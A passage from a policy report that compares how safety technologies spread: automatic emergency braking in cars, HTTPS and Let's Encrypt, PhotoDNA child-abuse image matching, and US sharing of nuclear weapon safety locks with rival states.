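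Most of the carmakers' standard systems did better in the IIHS test than the pledge required. By 2022 so many cars did well that IIHS decided to drop the test from its award criteria. Carmakers fitted these better systems even though the pledge gave them no reason to exceed its low requirement.

Critics also complain that the pledge delayed a binding rule. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog and other safety advocates petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 to make AEB compulsory, and the agency refused a year later. In 2021 Congress ordered it to write a rule, and NHTSA published a proposal in May 2023. For stability control, the agency took about six years after an earlier order from Congress to bring nearly all new vehicles under a requirement. On a similar timetable, an AEB rule begun in 2016 could have taken full effect in about 2022, before the pledge's deadline.

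That rule might have been weaker than the one NHTSA eventually wrote, because the technology was less advanced in 2016. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argued in 2023 that the pledge had made AEB standard years before any law required it and that a regulation would build on that progress. But NHTSA could have accepted the pledge and started writing a rule at the same time. The critics are probably right that the pledge made a rule seem less urgent, although the agency might have moved slowly even without the pledge.

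### The federal standard of 2024

NHTSA adopted the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in April 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, so a carmaker cannot leave AEB off its heavy pickups and compensate by installing it on smaller vehicles.

The rule requires a car to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, compared with 50 mph in the 2023 proposal. The pledge's tests went no higher than 25 mph, and a car at 62 mph has about six times as much kinetic energy. The car must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

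The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for carmakers, objected that avoiding every collision at up to 62 mph was not practicable with available technology. In January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. The 2024 rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, so in late 2026 it was still legal to sell a new car without AEB in the United States.

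## Encrypted web connections (HTTPS)

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the set of rules that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. Netscape, an early browser maker, released the underlying encryption in 1995, and it became an open standard in 1999. In 2015 browsers still loaded more than half of all pages without HTTPS, but by about 2020 Chrome was loading 95–99% of pages over it. Between those years, a non-profit organisation made HTTPS free and largely automatic to set up, and browser makers began penalising websites that lacked it.

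### What HTTPS protects

Without encryption, anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi router, can read the pages or change them. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, list three protections that HTTPS adds:

- Confidentiality means that others on the network cannot read what the browser and the site send each other.
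- Integrity means that they cannot alter it.
- Authentication means that the browser has reached the site named in the address and not an impostor.

The third protection depends on certificates. A certificate is a file that links a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key that only the real site can use. An issuer, called a certificate authority, checks that the applicant controls the domain and then digitally signs the file. Browser makers keep lists of issuers they trust, and a browser shows a warning if a site's certificate does not trace back to one of them.

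HTTPS does not hide which site a person is visiting or guarantee that the site is honest. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, were using HTTPS by 2019.

### Why small websites did without it

In 2015 the five largest commercial issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install it and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found that administrators had configured only 45% of certificates correctly, and about 13% so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners also let about 20% of certificates expire before renewing them, which can trigger a browser warning.

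A site owner could therefore lose visitors by setting up HTTPS badly, but lost almost nothing by ignoring it. The harm from unencrypted connections fell on visitors, as internet providers inserted advertisements into pages and built profiles of their customers, governments monitored traffic, and attackers added malicious code. For the owner of a small blog, two terms in the adoption condition were close to zero: A (the losses the adopter itself avoids) and S (the gain from attracting visitors who cared). Banks and shops had more to lose from stolen passwords and card numbers, and the designers of HTTPS mainly had those uses in mind.

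Larger sites had other worries. The technology news site CNET feared that HTTPS would slow its pages, lower its search ranking and reduce its advertising income. All three improved after CNET switched, according to Justia's report on a talk at a 2017 Google conference. Google had reason to invite speakers with good results, but the example suggests that some companies overestimated P, the profit they would lose.

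### Two decades as an open standard

Kipp Hickman, an engineer at Netscape, designed and built the first released version of the encryption, called SSL, in about three months. Netscape included it in its Navigator 1.1 browser in March 1995, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books.

Microsoft was Netscape's main competitor, and two incompatible systems would have made it harder to sell things online. Tim Dierks, who edited the later standard, recalls on dotat.at that the two companies agreed to let the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, take over the protocol. They made some changes and renamed it TLS so the IETF would not appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's design. The result was Dierks and Allen's *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (1999).

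*Internet TAO*, a paper on the economics of the standard, describes such a handover as an implicit agreement to develop all future versions through the standards process. The agreement protects companies and users from sudden changes, but prevents any company from improving the protocol alone.

Anyone could read the specification and write software from it, whereas companies license some other safety software only in confidence. This openness helped browser and web server makers, but site owners still had to obtain certificates. From 2011, the issuer StartCom offered them free for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them. The fee caused trouble in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel their certificates.

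Engineers also tried to replace the certificate issuers. They published a free alternative called DANE in 2012, but browser makers and site owners each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. By 2019 no major browser supported it, and almost no sites used it.

### What changed between 2010 and 2018

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser extension that demonstrated the danger of encrypting only part of a site. Many sites encrypted their login page but not the cookie that kept a user logged in afterward. Anyone running Firesheep on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and take over the account. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in January 2010, and Twitter did the same in February 2012.

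In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, disclosed mass surveillance of internet traffic. Felt and colleagues write that publicity about surveillance and tampering prompted efforts across the industry to promote HTTPS. They also cite an earlier study which found that the number of top million sites with certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013, so some of the growth probably came before the disclosures had much effect.

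Google began using HTTPS in its search rankings in August 2014. This raised S for site owners who depended on search traffic, but Google called HTTPS only "a very lightweight signal".

The table shows these events alongside the share of pages loaded over HTTPS. The later figures come from Josh Aas, the head of the free certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, as quoted in eWeek; the digital rights group EFF (2017); and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). GetHTTPS, a website about certificates, gives the dates of Chrome's warnings.

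| Date | What happened | Pages loaded over HTTPS | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Firesheep | No comparable figure | |
| 2013 | Surveillance disclosures | No comparable figure | |
| August 2014 | Google's ranking signal | No comparable figure | |
| 2015 | | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | 39.5% | eWeek |
| August 2016 | | 46% | eWeek |
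| January–February 2017 | Chrome labels HTTP pages with password fields "Not secure" | About 50% | EFF |
| End of 2017 | | 66% | EFF |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all HTTP pages "Not secure" | No comparable figure | |
| May 2019 | | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |

The overall rise is clear, but small differences between rows may come from how each source counted. If someone opens nine unencrypted results from an encrypted search page, each in a new tab, the browser counts one encrypted page in ten. If she returns to the search page after each result, about half her page loads are encrypted. In February 2017, the HTTPS share for Chrome on Windows in the United States was 63% or 77%, depending on whether Google counted moves within a page, such as clicking through Facebook.

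### How automation removed the work as well as the price

Let's Encrypt began as two projects, one at the University of Michigan and EFF and the other at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They merged in 2013 and set up a non-profit organisation to run the service. Its system replaces the manual steps with an exchange between computers:

1. Software on the web server requests a certificate for a domain.
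2. Let's Encrypt sets a test that only someone in control of the domain should be able to pass, such as placing a particular file on the site.
3. Its computers check the result and issue the certificate.
4. The software installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days. Few people would want to renew them by hand every three months, so the short lifetime encourages them to automate renewal.

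Suppose a hosting company runs a million small sites. At the 2015 average price, certificates would cost $178 million a year. Free certificates would remove that cost, but installing them by hand, at an hour each, would still take a million hours a year, the work of about 500 full-time workers. Automation removes most of this labour, which is part of C, the cost of integration.

The price of a certificate and the labour of handling it also depend on each other. Aas and colleagues argue that an issuer can afford to give away millions of certificates only if no employee has to handle them. Automation is less useful when a certificate costs money, because somebody must arrange payment and an expired bank card can stop a renewal. The organisation spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or about three cents for each certificate in force in January 2019.

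The greatest change may have been that hosting companies began making the decision to adopt HTTPS for site owners. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many gave their customers HTTPS automatically, so the owner of a small site no longer had to know what a certificate was. One American company hosted nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates. Suppliers spread stability control in a similar way, but hosting companies could also add HTTPS to existing sites, whereas suppliers could not add stability control to cars already on the road.

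Let's Encrypt reached 100 million certificates in June 2017 and 1 billion about two and a half years later, according to Changelog's *Securing the web with Let's Encrypt*. Automation also made sites less likely to let certificates expire. In January 2019, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had expired certificates, compared with 3.9% of all sites with HTTPS.

Critics complain that Let's Encrypt makes it easier for phishing sites to look trustworthy. Aas and colleagues reply that issuers cannot monitor what sites publish, and that browsers can block dangerous pages more precisely. The reply is convincing because a certificate only confirms who controls a domain. But many users had learned to read the browser's padlock as a sign of safety, and browser makers have since moved towards marking unencrypted pages as unsafe instead.

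### Separating Let's Encrypt from the browser warnings

The rise in encrypted page loads is a poor measure of Let's Encrypt's influence, because a few large sites account for much of what people read. Until July 2019, none of the 100 most popular sites used its certificates. In early 2019, its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox, although more than a third of the top million sites with HTTPS used them.

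Its effect is clearer among small sites. Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of the top million sites that offered HTTPS rose from 30% to 40%. Chrome's first warnings began only at the end of that period, though Google had announced them in September 2016. Felt and colleagues credit the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added HTTPS. For the most popular sites, they credit public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

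Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 established sites that remained in the top million throughout.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | None |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 14% in the 13 months to February 2017, when certificates were free but Chrome had barely started its warnings. It fell by 38% in the next 11 months and by 32% in the year after that. The timing suggests the warnings mattered a lot to established sites. Let's Encrypt gained 10,127 sites in the 11 months after February 2017, only 55% of the fall, so many sites must have got certificates from other issuers.

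This comparison cannot prove that the warnings caused the change. Hosting companies were adding automatic certificates in the same months, and each site that switched made HTTPS look more normal. The two measures probably strengthened each other, because a warning gives a site owner a reason to switch and a free automatic certificate makes switching easy. Many of the researchers also had a stake in the answer. Felt worked at Google, most of Aas's co-authors had helped build Let's Encrypt, and Richard Barnes co-wrote both papers.

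The White House ordered US federal agencies to use HTTPS on their websites. 18F (2017), a government technology office, found that after the order, the share of executive-branch .gov domains supporting HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. Evidently, the government could spread HTTPS by direct order without waiting for public pressure, at least on sites it owned.

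### How browser makers police the issuers

Any trusted issuer can normally sign a certificate for any website, so one careless issuer endangers sites that have never dealt with it. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and makers of browsers and operating systems, writes common rules for checking applicants and issuing certificates. Browser makers enforce these rules by deciding which issuers to keep on their lists of trusted issuers. When they remove an issuer, visitors to its customers' sites will see warnings, so few sites will want its certificates.

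The penalty (F in the adoption condition) is then the loss of most of the issuer's business. The chance of detection (q) is also fairly high, because issuers record certificates in public logs that outsiders can search for mistakes. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's pledge, had neither a large penalty nor a high chance of detection.

In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after finding that Symantec had issued some improperly. Of the 141,000 sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, 17,215 used Symantec or its GeoTrust and Thawte brands in January 2018, and 561 did a year later. Many had moved to DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business. Google took similar action against Entrust in 2024, citing repeated failures to follow the rules.

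Browser makers can block compromised certificates within hours. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported having the private keys to eight certificates that eMudhra, an Indian issuer, used to sign other certificates. eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so they were easy to work out. An attacker with the keys could have impersonated any website. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

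eMudhra then announced that it would leave the international certificate business. Its answers about how it handled its other keys did not satisfy the Google team that manages Chrome's list, which explained its decision in Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Chrome would no longer trust certificates that eMudhra issued after 16 November 2026. Older ones would keep working, which spared its customers a sudden loss of visitors.

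This power is limited, because software that did not receive the browser makers' lists of blocked certificates had to wait for an update. The arrangement also gives a few companies great influence over their suppliers and competitors. Google, for example, runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, and also helps judge competing issuers. Several separate browser makers acted quickly in the eMudhra case, which suggests that they were responding to a real danger, but outsiders would find a less clear case harder to assess.

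Browser makers can also use their lists to retire old technology. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting issuers' keys that use the ECDSA P-256 signature method from 15 March 2027. Affected site owners have just over three months to replace their certificates before visitors start seeing a full-page warning. By comparison, most carmakers had more than five years to meet the American braking standard.

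### Chrome's default warnings and the remaining laggards

HTTPS use largely stopped growing after about 2020. In October 2025, excluding private sites such as company intranets, the HTTPS share in Chrome was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the remaining risk would persist indefinitely without further action, since an attacker needs only one unencrypted page.

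Google therefore decided to make Chrome ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. It turned this on in April 2026 for the more than 1 billion people using a stricter security setting. The wider rollout began with Chrome 154 on 22 September, slightly earlier than planned, according to 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026), a Japanese software news report. By 21 October it had reached all users.

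The new warning appears before the browser connects, when the user can still avoid the danger. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old "Not secure" label appeared too late for that, and people often overlooked it. But they think it was the strongest warning Chrome could give while unencrypted sites were common. If a browser had interrupted people on half the pages they opened in 2017, many would have switched to a competitor or learned to click through. Cheap certificates made stricter enforcement possible because they left few unencrypted sites to warn about.

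Nearly 95% of desktop users see none of these warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show such warnings by default for everyone, and hopes that others will follow.

Some of the remaining public sites use HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted address. Visitors don't see the unencrypted step, and Thompson and colleagues found that many of the organisations running these sites had not paid attention to it. Switching was not especially hard for them, so an automatic warning may be enough to get them to do it.

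Private sites are a harder problem, and Chrome exempts them from the default warning. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no issuer can confirm who owns it, and the owners cannot solve the problem with a free certificate. Connections to private sites are less dangerous because an attacker must already be on the local network to exploit them. Including these sites lowers the HTTPS share on Linux from nearly 97% to 84%.

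HTTPS use has also varied widely between countries. In February 2017 the typical Firefox user loaded 67% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, but only 37% in Japan and 33% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not say whether culture, old technology or law explained the gap. Certificates from Let's Encrypt were free in all three countries, so price alone is unlikely to be the reason.

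## PhotoDNA and confidential free licensing

PhotoDNA is software that checks uploaded pictures against fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a professor at Dartmouth College, developed it in 2009. Microsoft keeps its details confidential, unlike the public standard behind HTTPS, and gives the software free to organisations that pass vetting. Large platforms have used it for more than a decade. Even so, only 78 companies were using the main American list of fingerprints at the end of 2025, and the messaging app Telegram first joined such a scheme in December 2024, after its founder's arrest in France.

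### How the matching works

The harm falls mainly on the children in the images, because people keep sharing the pictures long after the abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American non-profit that receives reports of such images and passes them to the police. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC.

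An offender can defeat exact file comparison by resizing a picture or adding a small mark. Microsoft explains that PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. Together the numbers form a fingerprint, or hash, that changes little after small edits to the picture.

Suppose a hash had only four numbers, and the hash of an image on the list was 120, 45, 200 and 80. A slightly altered copy might have the hash 118, 47, 199 and 82. The differences between the two hashes add up to 7. For an unrelated photo with the hash 30, 160, 90 and 210, the differences add up to 445. A platform that counted any total below 20 as a match would catch the copy and ignore the unrelated photo. A higher limit would catch more heavily altered copies, but also wrongly flag more innocent pictures.

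The Next Web reported Microsoft's estimate that people upload 1.8 billion images a day, of which 720,000 are illegal. At that volume, even if software wrongly matched only one in a million of the legal images, it would flag about 1,800 of them every day.

Matching also finds only images that somebody has already identified. It cannot recognise new abuse, or an adult grooming a child in a chat.

### Secrecy and reach

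Farid (2019) told the US Congress that Microsoft had invited him in 2008 to a yearly meeting where about a dozen technology companies had found no solution in five years. He and Microsoft's researchers had a working system within a year. In SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), he stressed that he was one of a group that included Microsoft's engineers and lawyers. The work cost Microsoft millions of dollars, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (2011). Microsoft donated the software to NCMEC in 2009, and NCMEC planned to supply it free to companies that asked.

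The licence is still free but has conditions. According to Microsoft's *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits*, the online version is available only to qualified organisations that an outside vetting service has approved. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, can also pass on the licence to members and non-members. Microsoft withholds the technical details because publishing them could help offenders avoid detection.

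In August 2019, Facebook, now Meta, openly released its own matching tools. Davis and Rosen (2019) announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that anyone could download PDQ, which matches photos, and a companion program for videos. They wanted smaller developers and non-profits to use the tools, and they credited Microsoft for contributing PhotoDNA earlier.

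Companies can use an open tool without applying for it, and independent researchers can measure how often it makes mistakes. With PhotoDNA, researchers have to take more on trust. A public method also makes it easier for companies to calculate hashes in the same way, which they must do to exchange hashes without exchanging the illegal images.

The drawback is that offenders can study the method too. Because of this risk, Facebook worked with four universities on detecting attempts to get around its systems. Secrecy gives some protection, but that protection weakens as more companies hold copies of the software, since any of them could leak it. Microsoft's online version reduces the risk of a leak by keeping the program on Microsoft's own computers.

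No one knows how much secrecy has hindered offenders, so choosing between the two approaches is largely a matter of judgement. They can also be used together, since a picture altered to defeat one tool may still match in the other. Developers of AI safety tools face a similar choice about whether to release them openly.

Neither program is much use without a list of hashes of known images, and PDQ's release did not make those lists public. NCMEC's analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. A small company can download PDQ in minutes, but it still needs a trusted organisation to supply the hashes.

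### Who searches and who reports

Microsoft was using PhotoDNA in its Bing, SkyDrive and Hotmail services when Facebook adopted it in 2011. More than 70 companies and organisations, including Twitter, had adopted the original version by the time Microsoft launched an online version. The Next Web noted that the original took substantial time, money and expertise to run. The free licence had removed L from the adoption condition, but C (the cost of integration) stayed high until Microsoft offered to run the software itself.

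Farid says PhotoDNA produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC's CyberTipline received in 2018. He helped invent it, so he is not a neutral source. The figure also covers only the companies that were searching and does not measure how much the others missed.

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that American law requires companies to report abuse material once they become aware of it, but not to search for it. This gives a reluctant company a reason not to look, because each confirmed match creates a duty to report and more work for its staff. The children in the images are rarely its customers, so A (the losses the company itself avoids) may be small, and there is no federal penalty simply for failing to search.

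NCMEC publishes the number of reports from each company every year. Its totals for 2025 show how few companies account for most of them.

| Companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered to report to NCMEC | More than 2,000 |
| Sent at least one report in 2025 | Just over 300 |
| Used NCMEC's hash list at the end of 2025 | 78 |
| Together sent more than 75% of company reports | 5 |

The roughly 1,700 registered companies that reported nothing are not all refusing to search. Some may host few pictures, and others may use a different list and find no matches. The counts can also make a company that searches thoroughly look bad, because it will report more than a similar company that does not search. The counts are most useful for spotting a large image-sharing service that reports almost nothing.

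Some companies send reports that the police can hardly use. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Zoom, Grindr and X.AI, that each made at least 100 reports in 2025 but didn't give enough information in more than half of those reports to show where the offence took place. This comes close to adoption on paper, although some of the companies may simply have set up their reporting badly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Charles Grassley had written to technology companies about inadequate data. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Grindr, X.AI and Amazon AI Services in early 2026. It notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance, so its notices may have helped as much as the senator's letters.

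### Telegram's refusal

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, also keeps a list of hashes. The BBC's *Telegram U-turns and joins child safety scheme* reported that Telegram had repeatedly refused to work with the IWF or any similar scheme. NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection complained that the company had largely ignored them, according to NBC News' *Telegram ignored outreach from child safety watchdogs before CEO's arrest, groups say* (2024).

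French authorities arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024 and accused him of failing to cooperate with investigations into child abuse material, drug trafficking and fraud. Telegram called the arrest unfair, but over the next four months it agreed to give police some users' phone numbers in response to valid legal requests and began publishing regular reports on the content it removed. It joined the IWF on 4 December.

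The sequence suggests the arrest influenced the company's decision, since years of requests had failed. In the adoption condition, the expected penalty (qF) had risen sharply, and it now fell on the founder personally. The company did not give this as its reason.

Telegram had refused to use outside organisations' lists or to work with those organisations. Privacy is a poor explanation for this refusal, although the company presented itself as a defender of privacy. Most of its traffic lacked end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and recipient to read a message. Telegram also said it was already using hash matching to help remove hundreds of thousands of items a month, so it evidently did not object in principle to the technique.

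Its agreement has limits, too. IWF (2024) announced that Telegram would check the public parts of its service, which leaves private chats uncovered.

### Apple's objection

Apple designed and announced its own system, which would have compared photos with known abuse images on the user's device. PhotoDNA normally checks files that have reached a company's servers. Apple dropped its system after objections about privacy. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to a December 2022 post on that decision.

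A group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning everyone's phones and computers amounts to bulk interception. Once the scanner is installed, a government could press the company to add other kinds of pictures to the list, and users could not easily tell because they see only hashes. The IWF argues that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Both arguments can be right, because a tool that reveals very little about innocent pictures today could be misused with a different list.

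Apple's case is closer to principled disagreement than Telegram's. The objection was to where the scanning would happen and what it might lead to, and Apple had already spent money building a system. Apple also offers Communication Safety, discussed by Tsai, which helps protect children from sending or receiving nude pictures. It does not replace the system Apple dropped, because its purpose is not to catch adults who share abuse images.

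The decision leaves some known images undetected, whether or not it is principled. Objecting to scans of people's devices does not justify failing to check unencrypted files on a company's own servers. A company that relies on this objection should be able to explain what it does about those files.

### When the law discourages searching

European Union law has at times hindered companies that wanted to scan messages. New definitions brought messaging and webmail under strict confidentiality rules in December 2020. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 to let companies keep scanning voluntarily, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the Parliament and member states could not agree on an extension.

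In Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue anyway. A European Commission spokesperson said companies could no longer search private messages without a legal basis, according to heise online's *Chat control*. Companies therefore now risked a penalty for using the safety method, and these four were prepared to take that risk.

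The European Parliament and Council of the EU restored the exemption in July with the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which applies until 3 April 2028. It allows voluntary scanning but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it. Companies must also publish their error rates every year, which should give outsiders some of the evidence they have lacked because the software is confidential.

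Permanent rules are still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out the positions in late November. Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. At least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

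*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that important points were still unsettled on 2 December, with the talks due to finish on 8 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer campaigns against the plan, but the number of signatories is a good reason not to treat every opponent of scanning as a laggard.

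Britain has gone further towards requiring hash matching. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules on 16 November. They extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

### AI image generators

Makers of AI image generators can use hash matching to check training images and user uploads. It works less well on a model's output, because a newly generated image is not on any hash list until someone has found and classified it.

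Some AI companies do search for abuse material. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in training data, though none had information that could lead police to an offender or victim. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, 80 times as many as in a similar period of 2024, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The increase could reflect more searching, more users or more abuse.

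Adoption across the industry is much harder to judge. A report to NCMEC shows that a company found something, but not whether it used hash matching or checks every upload. X.AI and Invoke AI, for example, are among the 12 companies whose reports often lacked a location. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lists include known AI-generated images, so platforms such as Telegram can block further copies even when the generator had no checks.

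## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology with rivals

Governments cannot share nuclear safety methods the way Microsoft can share PhotoDNA. Microsoft can run the software on its own computers, so other companies can use it without learning how it works, but no country would let a rival operate the locks on its warheads. The United States explained a simple safety method to the Soviet Union and worked on more complex ones with Russia, but did not share its weapon locks with China or Pakistan.

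The leader in nuclear weapon safety has an unusually strong reason to share what it knows. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war that kills people in other countries, so the United States benefits when a rival's weapons are safer. But the same knowledge might help the rival build better weapons, or make it more willing to deploy the ones it has.

### Coded locks and accident sensors

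A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock meant to stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code. Commanders release the code only when the country's leader orders the weapon's use. The lock protects against thieves, rogue officers and allies acting alone.

An environmental sensing device protects against accidents by keeping a nuclear weapon from arming until the device detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls from a lorry or burns in a crashed aircraft is not exposed to those conditions, so it should not produce a nuclear explosion.

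Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined a congressional tour of NATO bases in December 1960. He saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a single American sentry guarding them. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, developed locks to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries.

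Some commanders worried that a lock could stop a weapon from working in a war. In the adoption condition, this is P, the loss of performance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the United States, which invented the locks, had used some of them in a way that gave little protection.

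### Four decisions about sharing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares four American decisions about sharing nuclear weapon safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He distinguishes basic techniques, which another country can copy once it understands the idea, from complex ones, which engineers must adapt to a particular weapon.

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials and scientists explained the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons to their Soviet counterparts. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, also discussed it in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation. Early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about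 weapons. The Soviet Union later had coded locks, though it is hard to say how much the American explanation contributed.

**China, 1990–1999.** Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1990s. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the warhead, and the US government refused because explaining them could reveal too much about weapon design. American and Chinese laboratories worked together in the mid-1990s on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but that work stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

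Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that militants might seize one. The United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites. David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times reported in 2007 that this aid had cost almost $100 million and included helicopters and night-vision goggles. It did not include permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. American officials thought the law prevented them from sharing PALs, and Pakistani officials suspected that American parts might contain a hidden "kill switch" for disabling their weapons.

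**Russia, 1994–2007.** The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992. In December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, and their engineers then met repeatedly for more than a decade. Both sides already had advanced weapons and long experience keeping them safe, so they could discuss principles and test results while each built its own devices.

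### Tacit knowledge and fear of backdoors

Ding argues that complex methods spread only where engineers can pass on tacit knowledge. A written description can explain what a sensor should detect, but not every way it might fail inside a particular warhead. Engineers learn about these failures through testing and by talking to people who have made the same mistakes, much as HAZOP leaders learn to run a meeting. Such conversations about nuclear weapons touch on secrets, so they require trust that takes years to build.

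The recipient also has to trust the provider. A government that finds a backdoor in its warheads too late has lost its deterrent, so even a small suspicion greatly increases P. A government can avoid this danger by building its own lock from a general idea, as the Soviet Union could. If the method is complex, the government needs more outside help and has more trouble checking what it receives.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, describes how personal ties with China developed. The American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. After Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978, he invited Agnew to China and arranged for him to be the first Westerner to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site.

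Agnew collected rock samples there with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how the ground at the site carried shock waves. Knowing this can help a country estimate the size of another's nuclear tests from a distance. Even a friendly exchange between scientists can therefore produce intelligence, so both governments have reason to be cautious.

### Politics, proliferation and secrecy

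There are simpler possible explanations than Ding's. The United States might share safety technology with friends and refuse it to enemies, or it might refuse whenever sharing could encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons.

| Recipient | Technique | Contact between weapons engineers | Political relations | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Basic | Little | Hostile | Yes |
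| China | Complex | Some, until 1999 | Mixed | No |
| Pakistan | Complex | Very little | Poor, then allied after 2001 | No |
| Russia | Complex | Close | Friendly at first, then worse | Yes |

How friendly the United States was with a country is a poor guide to whether it shared nuclear weapon safety technology. It explained weapon locks to the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, yet withheld them from Pakistan when the two governments were allies.

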